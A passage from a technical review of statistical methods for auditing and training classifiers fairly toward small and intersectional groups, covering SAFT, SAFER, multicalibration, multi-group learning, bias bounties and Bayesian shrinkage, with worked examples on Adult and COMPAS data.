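t × σ / √α,

where σ is the standard deviation of the performance measure in the whole sample, and t shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

Below a minimum share p*, which the auditor chooses, the margin becomes t × σ × p*^(3/2) / α², so halving a group's share quadruples its margin. In a sample of a million, a group with a share of 0.1% has 1,000 members. With the 1% minimum from the experiments, its margin would be 100 times that of a group with a 1% share, although its standard error is only about three times as large. An auditor with so many records could choose a lower minimum share.

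The guarantee requires a bounded performance measure and a family of groups with finite VC dimension. Under these conditions, the probability that all bounds hold approaches the chosen level as the sample grows, for any population, but it can fall short in small samples. In one simulation with a target of 90%, all the bounds held in 81% of trials with 200 records and 88% of trials with 1,600.

Cherian and Candès treat certifying and flagging as separate tasks with different standards of proof. Because a false certificate is worse than a false alarm, they limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate. They limit only the expected proportion of flags that are false.

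The flagging method was applied to 6,781 COMPAS records to find groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above the average. Allowing an expected 10% of flags to be false, it flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among African American defendants, it found the disparity mainly in the younger ones.

An auditor can therefore sort groups into those that meet the standard, those that do not, and those whose status is unresolved. Small groups often remain unresolved. In the simulation above, with 100 records, the method certified just 15% of the groups that truly met the standard.

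### A test that changes with group size

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* proposes SAFT, a method for groups so small that the usual formulas fail. SAFT compares a group's rate of positive decisions with the rate for everyone else. It first counts the positive and negative decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a Wald test, which relies on the normal approximation. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which combines the data with a prior assumption about the rates. In both cases, SAFT reports a violation if the 95% interval for the difference between the two rates excludes zero.

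The default prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary person to each of the four counts. In one test set from Adult, for example, there were two girls under 18 whose race the data list as "Other", and the classifier gave neither a positive label. Their observed rate is zero, which has no uncertainty under the Wald formula, so the Wald interval puts the girls' rate 19 to 20 points below everyone else's. Bootstrapping gives the same narrow interval, because every sample from two negative decisions contains only negative decisions. The Bayesian interval runs from 19 points below everyone else to 49 points above, so SAFT finds no violation.

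The prior matters most for groups with the least data. Replacing the default prior with priors drawn from the training data lowered the top of the girls' interval from 49 points above everyone else to between 0 and 4 points above. For the 1,522 Black people in the same test set, the Wald test and the default Bayesian calculation gave almost identical intervals, about 10 to 13 points below everyone else.

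The choice of test made a modest difference overall. Across 20 random splits of Adult, SAFT found 1,097 violations. When the researchers lowered the limit from 30 to 1, which sent nearly all groups to the Wald test, the number rose to 1,159.

The researchers also compared SAFT with the size-weighted product on Adult and COMPAS. No single tolerance for the product separated the groups with significant disparities from the others, so any fixed tolerance would either miss some significant disparities or flag some that chance could explain.

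Even with SAFT, some groups are too small for any disparity to be detectable. If a lender rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members before SAFT can report discrimination against it, even if the lender rejects every one of them.

SAFT tests whether the difference is exactly zero, so with a great deal of data it can report differences too small to matter. If two halves of a sample of a million people have approval rates of 49.9% and 50.1%, the difference is borderline statistically significant. An auditor who cares about the size of a gap has to add a tolerance, as Cherian and Candès do.

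Antonio Ferrara's doctoral thesis of June 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, includes SAFT among its methods for replacing single estimates with tests. An appendix to the original SAFT paper describes the approach as combining Bayesian models with concentration inequalities, which are error bounds that hold at every sample size. But the proofs use the central limit theorem, so the stated error rate for larger groups is only approximate. The Bayesian part doesn't require a large sample, but its intervals depend on the prior.

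### Penalising only significant gaps

SAFT gives a yes or no answer, which says nothing about how large a violation is and is of little use in training. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* replaces it with a quantity called the significant excess. If the confidence interval for a group's gap runs from l to u, where negative numbers mean a rate below everyone else's, the significant excess is

max(0, l, −u).

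A gap's significant excess is the distance from zero to the nearest end of its interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. A gap of 20 points with an interval from 11 to 29 has a significant excess of 11 points. The same gap with an interval from −2 to 42 has none. A model's overall score is the average over all groups, without weighting by size.

The paper's training method, SAFER, adds a penalty for gaps that exceed what chance could explain. For each group, it compares two explanations of the classifier's decisions, one in which the group and everyone else have separate rates and one in which they share a single rate. The likelihood-ratio statistic Λ is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods of the two explanations. If √Λ is above 1.96, the gap is significant at about the 5% level, and the penalty is roughly

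|gap| × (1 − 1.96 / √Λ).

Below that threshold, the penalty quickly falls towards zero. The paper calls this mechanism a gate.

Suppose a classifier recognises 85% of truly positive people in the general population but only 70% in one group. If the group has ten truly positive members, √Λ is about 1.2 and the gate is closed. If it has 100, √Λ is about 3.8 and the penalty is about 7 points. The gate opens at about 27 truly positive members.

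Training requires quantities that change smoothly, so SAFER replaces each yes-or-no decision with a number that rises steeply from 0 to 1 around the cut-off for a positive decision. It also adds a very small penalty that applies whether or not a gap is significant, because otherwise training stalls as gaps approach the significance threshold. If every gap is well below that threshold, the fairness terms barely change the model.

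The researchers chose the likelihood ratio because a Wald statistic can become enormous when a tiny group's observed rate is close to 0 or 1. When they trained a version on the Adult dataset using the Wald statistic, groups with such extreme rates made up 2.7% of the total but accounted for 99% of the fairness penalty.

In the main experiments, the researchers required each method to cut the average significant excess to at most half its level under ordinary training. They compared the methods' log loss on new data, where lower is better. The fairness criterion was equal true positive rates. The simple penalty in the table below applies to every observed gap, significant or not.

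| Dataset | SAFER | Simple penalty on all gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German Credit | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan credit defaults | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| US public health coverage | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER had the lowest log loss of the seven methods on all five datasets, but its lead was substantial only on Adult. The gate contributed little to that lead. Removing it made no difference on COMPAS and lowered accuracy on Adult only when the penalty was strong. The gate helped most clearly in the German Credit experiment described earlier, where almost none of the gaps were significant.

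We can learn little about small groups from these results, because the score counts any gap that is not statistically significant as zero. A method could leave the disparity in every small group unchanged and still score well.

### What happens to the gaps that are not significant?

Small groups can therefore also lose protection because the test misses real gaps. The researchers measured how often it detects one, using artificial data in which the classifier recognised 85% of truly positive people in a large reference group and 70% in much smaller groups. The gap was significant in about 9% of tests when a small group had five truly positive members, 52% when it had 30, and 95% when it had 120. In a related experiment with no real gap, the test still found a significant one about 7% of the time, so with five truly positive members it barely distinguishes a real gap of 15 points from none.

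The related experiment also tested whether SAFER harms small groups by ignoring such gaps. It included 12 groups with a real gap of 15 points and an average of about six truly positive members in the training data. The table shows their average gap under three kinds of training, with two strengths of each penalty.

| Training | Log loss on new data | Average gap, training data | Average gap, new data |
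|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.356 | 18.5 points | 20.0 points |
| SAFER, moderate | 0.381 | 13.9 points | 17.0 points |
| Simple penalty on all gaps, moderate | 0.381 | 10.8 points | 18.2 points |
| SAFER, strong | 0.457 | 8.7 points | 12.9 points |
| Simple penalty on all gaps, strong | 0.466 | 9.5 points | 16.3 points |

On new data, the smallest groups did at least as well under SAFER as under a penalty on all gaps. At moderate strength, the penalty on all gaps reduced their gaps more than SAFER did in the training data but less on new data, which suggests that it was partly fitting noise. The results varied considerably between runs, and strong penalties made the predictions much worse.

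The small groups probably gained because of how the researchers built the data. The classifier could not see which group a person belonged to, and all the disadvantaged groups had the same kind of disadvantage, so a change that helped the larger groups also helped the smaller ones. A small group whose disadvantage has a different cause might not benefit in this way.

Whether an audit neglects small groups also depends on what it reports. Suppose a lender approves 50% of all applicants but only 30% of those in one group. The table uses SAFT's rule for choosing the interval and treats the 50% as known exactly.

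| Group members in the data | 95% interval for the group's approval rate | Significant excess | Largest gap the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% to 52% | 0 | 35 points |
| 100 | 21% to 39% | 11 points | 29 points |
| 1,000 | 27% to 33% | 17 points | 23 points |

The significant excess corresponds to the optimist's presumption, because it counts only the part of a gap that the data establish. It also creates the optimist's incentive to keep less data. A developer who deletes 900 of a group's 1,000 records improves the group's score from 17 points to 11, and one who keeps only 20 improves it to zero. The largest gap that the data allow corresponds to the pessimist's presumption and creates an incentive to collect more data, because it falls as the number of records grows. If an audit published only the significant excess, the group of 20 would look the same as a group with no disparity.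 Publishing both figures would show that the group might be facing a very large one.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a group as unresolved if its gap is not significant, and reporting its observed gap, interval and size, along with the smallest gap the audit could have detected. It suggests collecting more data, combining groups, or adopting policies that do not depend on statistical significance. If a group is too small for any result to be significant, the paper recommends examining the decision process, including which features the model uses and how a protected attribute could affect the outcome. For example, a lending rule that deducts points for a particular nationality is evidence of discrimination even if only one applicant has that nationality.

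## What can training guarantee to each group separately?

A shortage of data limits training as well as audits. Some training methods can still guarantee, for each group in a family separately, that predictions are accurate on average or nearly as accurate as the best available rule could make them. The strength of the guarantee depends on how many members of the group are in the data for some methods, and on the group's share of the population for others, as in subgroup fairness.

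### Calibration within every group

Many systems give each person a probability, such as a 30% chance of repaying a loan, instead of a yes or no decision. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that 30% of the applicants with a prediction of 30% do repay. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) require calibration within every group in a large family, a condition they call multicalibration.

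For a group S and a predicted value v, let S_v be the members of S whose prediction is v. The predictor is calibrated on S with tolerance τ if, for every v,

|v − average true probability in S_v| ≤ τ,

leaving out at most a fraction τ of the group. It is multicalibrated if this holds for every group in the family.

A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that each group's average prediction match its average true probability. Suppose every member of a group has a 50% chance of repaying. A predictor that gives half of them 0% and the other half 100% satisfies multiaccuracy but is not calibrated.

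Predictions can be calibrated for a broad group and still treat some of its members unfairly. Suppose 30% of 1,000 minority applicants would repay a loan, and a lender predicts a 30% chance of repayment for each. These predictions are calibrated for the minority as a whole. But 400 of the applicants have steady jobs and a 60% chance of repaying, while the other 600 have a 10% chance. If the family of groups includes "minority applicants with steady jobs", multicalibration requires the lender to distinguish those applicants from the rest.

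The training algorithm starts with a prediction of 50% for everyone and sorts predictions into narrow ranges. For each group and each range, it compares the average prediction with the observed rate of positive outcomes. If the two differ by more than a set margin, it raises or lowers the group's predictions in that range by the difference. It repeats this until no difference exceeds the margin. In the lending example, three corrections are enough.

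| Category corrected | People | Old prediction | New prediction | Fall in total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All minority applicants | 1,000 | 50% | 30% | 40 |
| Minority applicants with steady jobs | 400 | 30% | 60% | 36 |
| Minority applicants still at 30% | 600 | 30% | 10% | 24 |

The last column shows the sum, over all applicants, of the squared difference between the prediction and the true probability. Correcting one group can make predictions worse for an overlapping group, but every correction lowers this total, so the process has to end. To make predictions for new people, a developer can store the corrections as a list and apply them in order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

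### How calibration guarantees depend on size

A correction of a given number of points lowers the total squared error in proportion to the number of people it covers, so smaller groups may require many more corrections. Smaller groups also require more data, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues set a minimum group share, α_min. Every group above this minimum gets the same tolerance τ, and groups below it get no guarantee.

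For multiaccuracy, the required sample grows in proportion to 1/α_min. If the minimum share is ten times smaller, the sample must be ten times larger, so the smallest protected group still needs the same number of members. For multicalibration, the bound on the sample size grows as 1/α_min^(3/2), so the same change makes it about 32 times larger. This is partly because the algorithm has to check small categories within each group. In a sample of 100,000, a 1% group has about 1,000 members. If τ and the width of each prediction range are both 0.1, the algorithm checks categories as small as 1% of that group, or about ten people.

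Later work often weights each group's error by the group's size instead of setting a minimum share. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) multiplies a group's share of the population by its average calibration error and requires the product to be at most ε for every group. The limit on a group's average calibration error is therefore inversely proportional to its size, just as in subgroup fairness.

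The paper proves that this guarantee takes on the order of 1/ε³ people, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the number of groups grows even slowly as ε shrinks. Halving ε therefore takes eight times as many people. Calibration for the population as a whole takes only 1/ε², because a predictor that gives everyone the overall average is calibrated. Small groups need especially large samples because of the size weight. To keep the same limit in a group one-tenth as large, a developer would have to make ε ten times smaller, which takes a thousand times as many people under this bound.

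A third version comes from Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, a multicalibration method developed at Meta. They scale the tolerance by

√(share × average of p(1 − p) in the group),

where p is the prediction. This is the square-root weight that sampling error justifies. Their test measure likewise expresses each group's calibration error in standard errors and reports the largest value, so a small group can be the worst one if the evidence is strong enough.

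### Does multicalibration conflict with accuracy?

A predictor that gave everyone their true probability would be multicalibrated for every possible group, so multicalibration does not conflict with accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that making an existing predictor multicalibrated raises its average squared error by less than 6τ, and that any large change in its predictions is an improvement.

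Equal error rates are a different goal from multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts the risk of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Accurate predictions may produce a higher false positive rate for Ashkenazi customers, which would count against the company under subgroup fairness. Multicalibration allows this difference but requires the company to look for differences in risk among Ashkenazi customers rather than rely on ancestry alone.

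Accurate predictions do not correct injustice that has already affected the outcomes. If past discrimination has lowered a group's salaries, a calibrated predictor will reflect the group's resulting lower chance of repaying a loan. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that preferential treatment may be justified in such cases.

### Multicalibration in large systems

MCGrad does not need a list of groups. The developer names the protected features, and the method trains decision trees on those features and the model's current prediction. The trees find regions where predictions are too high or too low and correct those predictions. Because the corrections change the predictions, the method repeats the process until the average loss on held-out data stops improving.

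Tax and colleagues report that Meta uses the method in hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. It significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard method that adjusts all predictions with a single curve, on 24 of the 27 models tested in live experiments. Across more than 120 models on another Meta platform, it improved log loss for 88.7% and overall calibration error for 86.0%.

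These results show that multicalibration can work at scale without making most models less accurate. They are poor evidence about small groups, which barely affect overall measures. The stopping rule also gives small groups little weight because it uses the average log loss. If another round of training lowers the loss by 0.1 for a group that makes up 1% of the data but raises it by 0.002 for everyone else, the average gets worse and the method discards the round.

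Removing the stopping rule would be risky, though. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves that the calibration error on the training data shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. But its experiments show that training has to stop early for the model to do well on held-out data.

MCGrad also limits how finely a tree can divide people. Each final branch must have a minimum total of p(1 − p), summed over the people in it, where p is a person's predicted probability. If the minimum were 20, a branch would need at least 80 people with predictions of 50%, or about 420 with predictions of 5%. This prevents the trees from fitting noise, but it also prevents a single tree from making a separate correction for a group below the minimum.

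A separate correction step is not always worthwhile. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes earlier benchmark tests in which some models with ordinary calibration were better multicalibrated than models trained on part of the data and corrected with the rest. Splitting the data is especially harmful for small groups, because it leaves even fewer of their members for each step.

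### Matching the best rule for each group

Multi-group learning gives a guarantee about errors instead of probabilities. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, start with a family of groups and a set of candidate rules. They look for a single predictor f that satisfies

error of f in g ≤ lowest error of any candidate rule in g + ε

for every group g above a minimum share. The best rule may differ from group to group, so f usually has to combine several. This is easy if the groups share no members, because each person can get their own group's best rule. It is harder if a person belongs to several groups whose best rules disagree.

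Suppose the best available rules have error rates of 10% for the majority and 20% for a minority whose outcomes are harder to predict. Equalizing error rates would require raising the majority's rate to 20%, while minimax training would only keep both rates at or below 20%. Multi-group learning requires rates close to 10% and 20%, so raising the majority's error rate never helps to meet that requirement. Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, argue that the goal of multi-group learning suits cases where people mainly want accurate decisions, such as medical treatment.

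The minority's error rate is still twice the majority's, however, and the guarantee allows this. The guarantee is also only as good as the candidate rules. Rothblum and Yona warn that a developer who wants to discriminate could choose candidate rules that all perform badly for a particular group, or delete the features that define the group.

The guarantee is also impossible for some measures of error, including the average of the false positive and false negative rates, as Blum and Lykouris prove. Suppose two groups share 20 people who look identical in the data, ten truly positive and ten truly negative. The first group also has 90 members who are clearly positive, and the second has 90 clearly negative members.

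| Label for the 20 shared people | Average of the two rates, first group | Average of the two rates, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 5% | 50% |
| Positive | 50% | 5% |
| Positive half the time, at random | 27.5% | 27.5% |

A predictor can achieve an average of 5% for either group, but not for both. The ten shared negatives are the only negatives in the first group but a tenth of those in the second, so mislabeling them affects the two averages very differently. The ordinary error rate counts every mistake within a group equally. It removes the conflict in this example because either label gives ten errors among the 110 members of each group.

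### How much data multi-group learning needs

Tosh and Hsu's near-optimal method brings every group within ε of its best rule with a sample on the order of

log(number of groups × number of rules) / (α × ε²),

where α is the smallest group's share. Since the sample multiplied by α is the expected number of members, a group needs the same number of members however small its share is. A developer who trained a separate model for one known group would need almost as many. The cost of protecting all the other groups at the same time is only logarithmic.

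Tosh and Hsu also propose a simpler method, Prepend, which builds a list of instructions. It starts with the rule that is most accurate overall. It then searches for a group and a rule that would clearly do better for that group, and puts "if the person is in this group, use this rule" at the top of the list. It repeats this until no group has a clearly better rule. For each new person, the first instruction that applies determines the prediction.

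Suppose a group makes up 2% of the population, and adding a rule would lower its error rate from 30% to 20%. That would lower the overall error rate by 0.2 percentage points. If the overall rate starts at 20% and every added rule lowers it by at least that much, the list can have at most 100 additions. Corrections for smaller groups lower the overall error rate less, so the list may have to be longer. A longer list can fit noise more easily, so Prepend's sample bound grows as 1/(α²ε³).

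The table shows how many people are needed to bring the smallest group within 5 points of its best rule, under each of the two methods and under a guarantee that limits only the product of a group's share and its excess error. The figures assume 1,000 groups, 1,000 rules and 95% confidence, and leave out the constants.

| Share of the smallest group | Near-optimal method | Size-weighted guarantee | Prepend |
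|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67,000 | 670,000 | 13 million |
| 1% | 670,000 | 67 million | 1.3 billion |
| 0.1% | 6.7 million | 6.7 billion | 130 billion |

The figures are useful only for comparing how the bounds grow. With its proven constants, the near-optimal method would need about 50 million members of each group, rather than the 6,700 the table implies.

The near-optimal method is also hard to use. It keeps a weight for every pair of a group and a rule, a million in this example, and its final predictor chooses at random among thousands of intermediate versions. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, from October 2026, avoids tracking every pair. Its algorithm repeatedly calls a training routine that finds the best pair for a weighted dataset, and it uses the smallest possible sample for its guarantee, apart from logarithmic factors. But that guarantee is weighted by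 group size, so it corresponds to the middle column of the table. The size-weighted quantity suits such routines because, as in auditing, it is a simple sum over people.

A simple and efficient method is available when the groups form a hierarchy, such as women, Black women and Black women over 60. According to *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024), a decision tree then achieves nearly the lowest error possible for each group, given the group's number of members. The result does not cover a set of groups that includes both "women" and "people over 60", because these groups overlap without one containing the other.

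When every group has a perfect rule, far less data is enough. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) gives an algorithm whose error in this case falls as log n/n, where n is the sample size, and proves that no method can do better in general. The rate improves to 1/n if someone chooses the group to evaluate without looking at the sample, so searching for the worst group afterwards slightly weakens the guarantee in training too.

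### When people arrive one at a time

A lender or a hospital makes decisions one after another and can learn from each result. Blum and Lykouris apply a method called sleeping experts to this setting. Each expert is a prediction rule attached to a group, and it is awake only when a member of that group arrives. The algorithm chooses at random among the awake experts, favouring those that would have made fewer mistakes than the algorithm did on earlier members of their groups.

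The regret for a group is the number of mistakes the algorithm makes about its members beyond those of the best rule for that group. With N experts, the regret is at most on the order of

√(T(g) × log N),

where T(g) is the number of members who have arrived so far. With 1,000 experts and leaving out constants, this is about 26 extra mistakes for a group with 100 arrivals, or 26 percentage points. For a group with 10,000 arrivals it is about 263 mistakes, or 2.6 points. The group's share of all arrivals does not matter, so a small minority gets a better guarantee as more of its members arrive, even if other groups grow faster.

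Blum and Lykouris interpret low regret as a reason for a group to stay in a shared system. Once enough of its members have arrived, the group would gain almost nothing by leaving to set up a lending agency with its own rules, but a group with few arrivals has no such assurance.

The guarantee assumes that the algorithm learns the true outcome for everyone, but a lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. One of Blum and Lykouris's solutions divides T applicants into T^(2/3) blocks and tests one randomly chosen person in each. With a million applicants, there are 10,000 blocks of 100 people. On average, only one member of a 100-person group is tested, which is too few to learn anything useful about the group. The regret bound also grows by a factor of T^(1/6), which is 10 here, so it again depends on the size of the whole population.

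Two other solutions avoid this problem. One learns separately for every combination of group memberships, so its bound grows exponentially with the number of groups. The other adapts the block lengths to the groups, but its regret grows as T(g)^(3/4) instead of the square root of T(g). Blum and Lykouris leave open whether an efficient method can avoid all of these drawbacks.

### Bias bounties

Software companies pay outsiders who find security flaws. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose a similar programme for unfair models. A participant submits a group for which the model performs badly, together with a rule that does better for that group. Some groups, such as photographs of partly covered faces, are hard for any model, so the rule is needed to show that improvement is possible. Participants can submit any group they can define,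 and nobody has to list the groups in advance.

The organisers test each submission on held-out data and accept it if

group share × reduction in the group's error rate ≥ ¾ε.

The programme adds each accepted group and its rule to the top of a list, as in Prepend. With ε = 0.05, a rule must lower the group's error rate by 7.5 percentage points if the group is half the population, and by 37.5 points if it is 10%. At this ε, the programme can never accept a rule for a group smaller than 3.75% of the population, even if the rule corrects a model that is wrong about every member.

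Globus-Harris and colleagues defend this with the usual argument from sampling error. But because participants can adapt each submission to earlier results, their theorem requires about 5.5 million held-out records for 1,000 submissions at ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence. A 3% group would have about 165,000 members in that sample, enough to measure its error rate with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. The programme would still have to reject every submission for that group.

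Prepend does not need this restriction when the number of groups is small. Tosh and Hsu show that the required improvement can then depend on the number of group members in the data instead of the group's share of the data.

The rewards also favour large groups. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest paying participants in proportion to a group's share of the population multiplied by the improvement for that group, which lets the organisers limit the total cost in advance. Lowering the error rate by 20 points for a 1% group would then earn the same as lowering it by 0.4 points for half the population. A participant who wants to earn money therefore has little reason to investigate small groups.

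A later submission can undo an earlier improvement. If the programme first accepts a rule for Black applicants and then one for women, the second rule replaces the first for Black women and may be worse for them. The framework therefore keeps every earlier version of the model. After each change, it checks whether an earlier version was better for any group already on the list, and restores that version's decisions for the group if the difference is large enough. But this check also multiplies the difference in error rates by the group's share of the population, so it guarantees only that a group's error rate won't exceed its lowest past rate by more than ε divided by that share. At ε = 0.05, the error rate for a group that makes up 10% of the population could rise again by up to 50 percentage points.

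Human judges do not need such a formula. Twitter's 2021 bounty for its image-cropping algorithm relied on written submissions and a panel of judges, who could in principle recognise harm to a group of any size. This took far more work, and the contest lasted only a week. Using judges also does not settle who should run the bounty. According to research on the needs of queer people described in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), companies that run their own bounties may have a conflict of interest. Companies also have little incentive to act on the findings, so the researchers call for the affected communities to own the programmes.

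## Can small groups be helped by other groups' data, or by more of their own?

An auditor who has records for only ten members of a group can use other groups' data to help estimate how the group is treated, or look for more members. Using other groups' data takes little effort and usually makes estimates more accurate, but it can mislead when the group's treatment is unusual. Collecting more records avoids that problem if there are more people to recruit.

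### Pulling estimates towards an average

As in SAFT's Bayesian calculation, an auditor can combine a group's data with a prior assumption about its rate. Suppose the prior is an approval rate of 50%, with as much weight as 20 observations, ten positive and ten negative. If a lender approves one of a group's ten applicants, the raw rate is 10%, but the estimate is

(1 + 10) / (10 + 20) = 37%.

With 10 approvals among 100 applicants, the raw rate is still 10%, but the estimate falls to 20/120, or 17%. Statisticians call this pull towards the prior "shrinkage". In general, the estimate gives a group's own rate a weight of n/(n + λ) and the prior the rest, where n is the number of group members and λ is the number of observations the prior is worth. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) uses the same weight to compare how stable the explanations of a model's decisions are across intersectional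 groups.

The auditor can estimate the prior from the other groups' data, a method called empirical Bayes. The prior is centred on their average rate and gets more weight the less the groups differ. A prior worth 20 observations suits groups whose true rates typically lie within about 11 percentage points of 50%. If the groups are that similar, most extreme rates among groups of ten are due to chance, and shrinking each group's rate toward the prior's centre lowers the average error.

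A group that the lender really does treat differently gets the same correction. Suppose the group's true approval rate is 10% and the overall rate is 50%. If one of the group's ten applicants is approved, shrinkage reduces the estimated gap from 40 points to 13. The 95% interval for the group's rate runs from about 20% to 54%, which excludes the true rate but includes the overall one, so the auditor finds no violation. Yet if the group's true rate were 50%, the chance of so few approvals would be only about 1%. Like the size weight, shrinkage makes the same disparity look smaller in a smaller group, although it depends on how many members of the group are in the data rather than on the group's share of the population.

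A better prior uses what is known about related groups. In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) predict each intersectional group's rate from its protected attributes, so that decisions about women in general inform the estimate for Black women. Their logistic regression adds up a separate effect for each attribute. A hierarchical version uses that sum as the centre of a prior and lets a group's estimate depart from it if the group has enough data.

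They tested these methods on 1% of the Adult and COMPAS data. With each method, they estimated both ε, the differential fairness measure based on the largest ratio between groups, and the largest product of share and gap. The table shows the average distance of these estimates from the full-data value, which they took as the median across all the methods.

| Method | Error in ε, Adult | Error in ε, COMPAS | Error in share times gap, Adult | Error in share times gap, COMPAS |
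|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 2.11 | 0.54 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Simple shrinkage | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Bayesian hierarchical regression | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.21 | 0.88 | 0.031 | 0.051 |

On Adult, an error of 2.11 means that raw rates misjudged the largest ratio by a factor of about eight, compared with a factor of 1.4 for the hierarchical model. The neural network did worst, perhaps because it has too many parameters for so little data. The hierarchical model was the only method that beat both raw rates and simple shrinkage in all eight tests of predicting groups' rates in new data. But even the best estimates of the largest product were off by at least 0.008, more than a tolerance of γ = 0.005.

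### Adding up the effects of attributes

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to any performance measure. In its main example, a model predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and the hospital refers the highest-scoring patients for extra care. An evaluation sample of 5,000 patients includes 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, but only six of those 620 are Hispanic. The raw referral rate for those six can only be 0%, 17%, 33% and so on.

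Structured regression estimates a group's rate as a sum. It starts from a baseline, adds an effect for each of the group's attributes (Hispanic, female, over 80), and adds a correction for that particular combination. It can also include other information, such as how often the group's members were in hospital the year before. The method chooses the effects that minimise

Σ (n(g)/σ²) × (estimate − raw rate)² + λ × (total size of all effects),

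where the sum runs over groups, n(g) is a group's number of members in the data, and σ² measures how much results vary between individuals. If λ is 0, the estimates equal the raw rates. If λ is very large, every group gets the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose a value in between by testing candidates on held-out data.

The method therefore allows attributes to interact but penalises interactions. A correction for an interaction can improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty in a large group, but usually not in a group of six patients. The correction is then zero, and the estimate is a sum of effects learned mostly from larger groups.

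That sum can miss the pattern that subgroup fairness was designed to find. In the original example of fairness gerrymandering, where only Black men and white women get positive labels, the estimate without corrections is 50% for all four groups. A large sample from each group would reveal the true rates, but a handful of records might not.

Herlihy and colleagues measured accuracy by treating 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population and drawing 20 samples of 5,000. Across six performance measures, structured regression was much more accurate than raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Empirical Bayes did about as well. The confidence intervals from structured regression were up to 20% narrower than standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. An auditor would need about 56% more records to narrow standard intervals by 20%. These results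 are averages over groups, so the estimates could still have large errors for a group whose treatment is unusual.

A second test covered five commercial speech recognition systems, which made the most errors for Black men and the fewest for white women. Structured regression moved both groups' estimated error rates towards the average, so the systems appeared to make fewer errors for Black men than they did in the raw data.

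The researchers found a clear interaction between race and sex when they treated 4,282 recordings as independent. But the recordings came from only 105 people, and when the researchers averaged the results for each speaker, they found evidence only for separate effects of race and sex. They caution that an interaction may still exist.

### Limiting how many people face a large gap

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, propose a standard that does not require a limit for every group. A classifier is probably intersectionally fair, with parameters ε and δ, if

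Pr[U > ε] ≤ δ,

where U is the disparity facing a randomly chosen person's group. In the simplest version, U is the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate, so at most a fraction δ of the population may belong to groups with gaps above ε.

Their example compares two classifiers in a population of 991 groups. One group makes up 1% of the population, and each of the others makes up 0.1%.

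| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, 1% group | 100% | 100% |
| Acceptance rate, 495 of the small groups | 50% | 100% |
| Acceptance rate, the other 495 small groups | 50% | 0% |
| Overall acceptance rate | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Largest share times gap | 0.00495 | 0.00495 |
| Smallest ε allowed when δ is 1% | 0.5 points | 50.5 points |

The 1% group has the largest product under both classifiers, so both classifiers narrowly pass at γ = 0.005 if the auditor checks each group separately. But under the second classifier, group membership determines every outcome. Probable intersectional fairness detects the change. (The paper prints δ as 0.99, but its definition gives 0.01.) Subgroup fairness would also detect it if the family of groups included the union of the 495 favoured groups, whose product is about 0.245.

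The new standard sets one allowance for the whole population, whereas subgroup fairness gives each group its own. In the earlier example of a city with ten ethnic minorities of 400 people each, every minority passes separately at γ = 0.005 despite a gap of 50 points. Together the minorities make up 4% of the population, so the classifier fails the new standard if δ is 1% and ε is below 50 points.

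A classifier would still pass however badly it treated a single minority of 400. In a city of 100,000, a δ of 1% can leave up to 1,000 people unprotected. They must belong to groups of at most 1,000, because a larger group would exceed the allowance. Molina and Loiseau accept this and suggest that an organisation might compensate the few people affected. But the organisation would need to know who they are, and the method is meant for cases where the data are too sparse to show that.

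Their main definition is weaker than the simple version. It compares how often two groups receive a randomly chosen decision, but draws both groups from among the people who received that decision. In the gerrymandering example, any two groups drawn this way always receive the decision, so the comparison finds no disparity and the classifier counts as perfectly fair. Comparing each group with the overall rate avoids this result.

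Molina and Loiseau also derive limits on intersectional disparities from marginal groups, which have more data. Suppose race and sex are independent, both in the population and among the people who receive each decision. If no race is more than 1.2 times as likely as another to receive a decision, and no sex more than 1.1 times, then no combination of the two is more than 1.32 times as likely as another. When attributes are not independent, the limit on the logarithm of the ratio rises by

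2√2 × s* / √δ,

where s* measures the dependence. An auditor can estimate s* from the whole sample without needing enough members of every group. But the formula multiplies s* by about 9 if δ is 10%, and by about 28 if δ is 1%, so the limit becomes weaker as the standard exempts fewer people.
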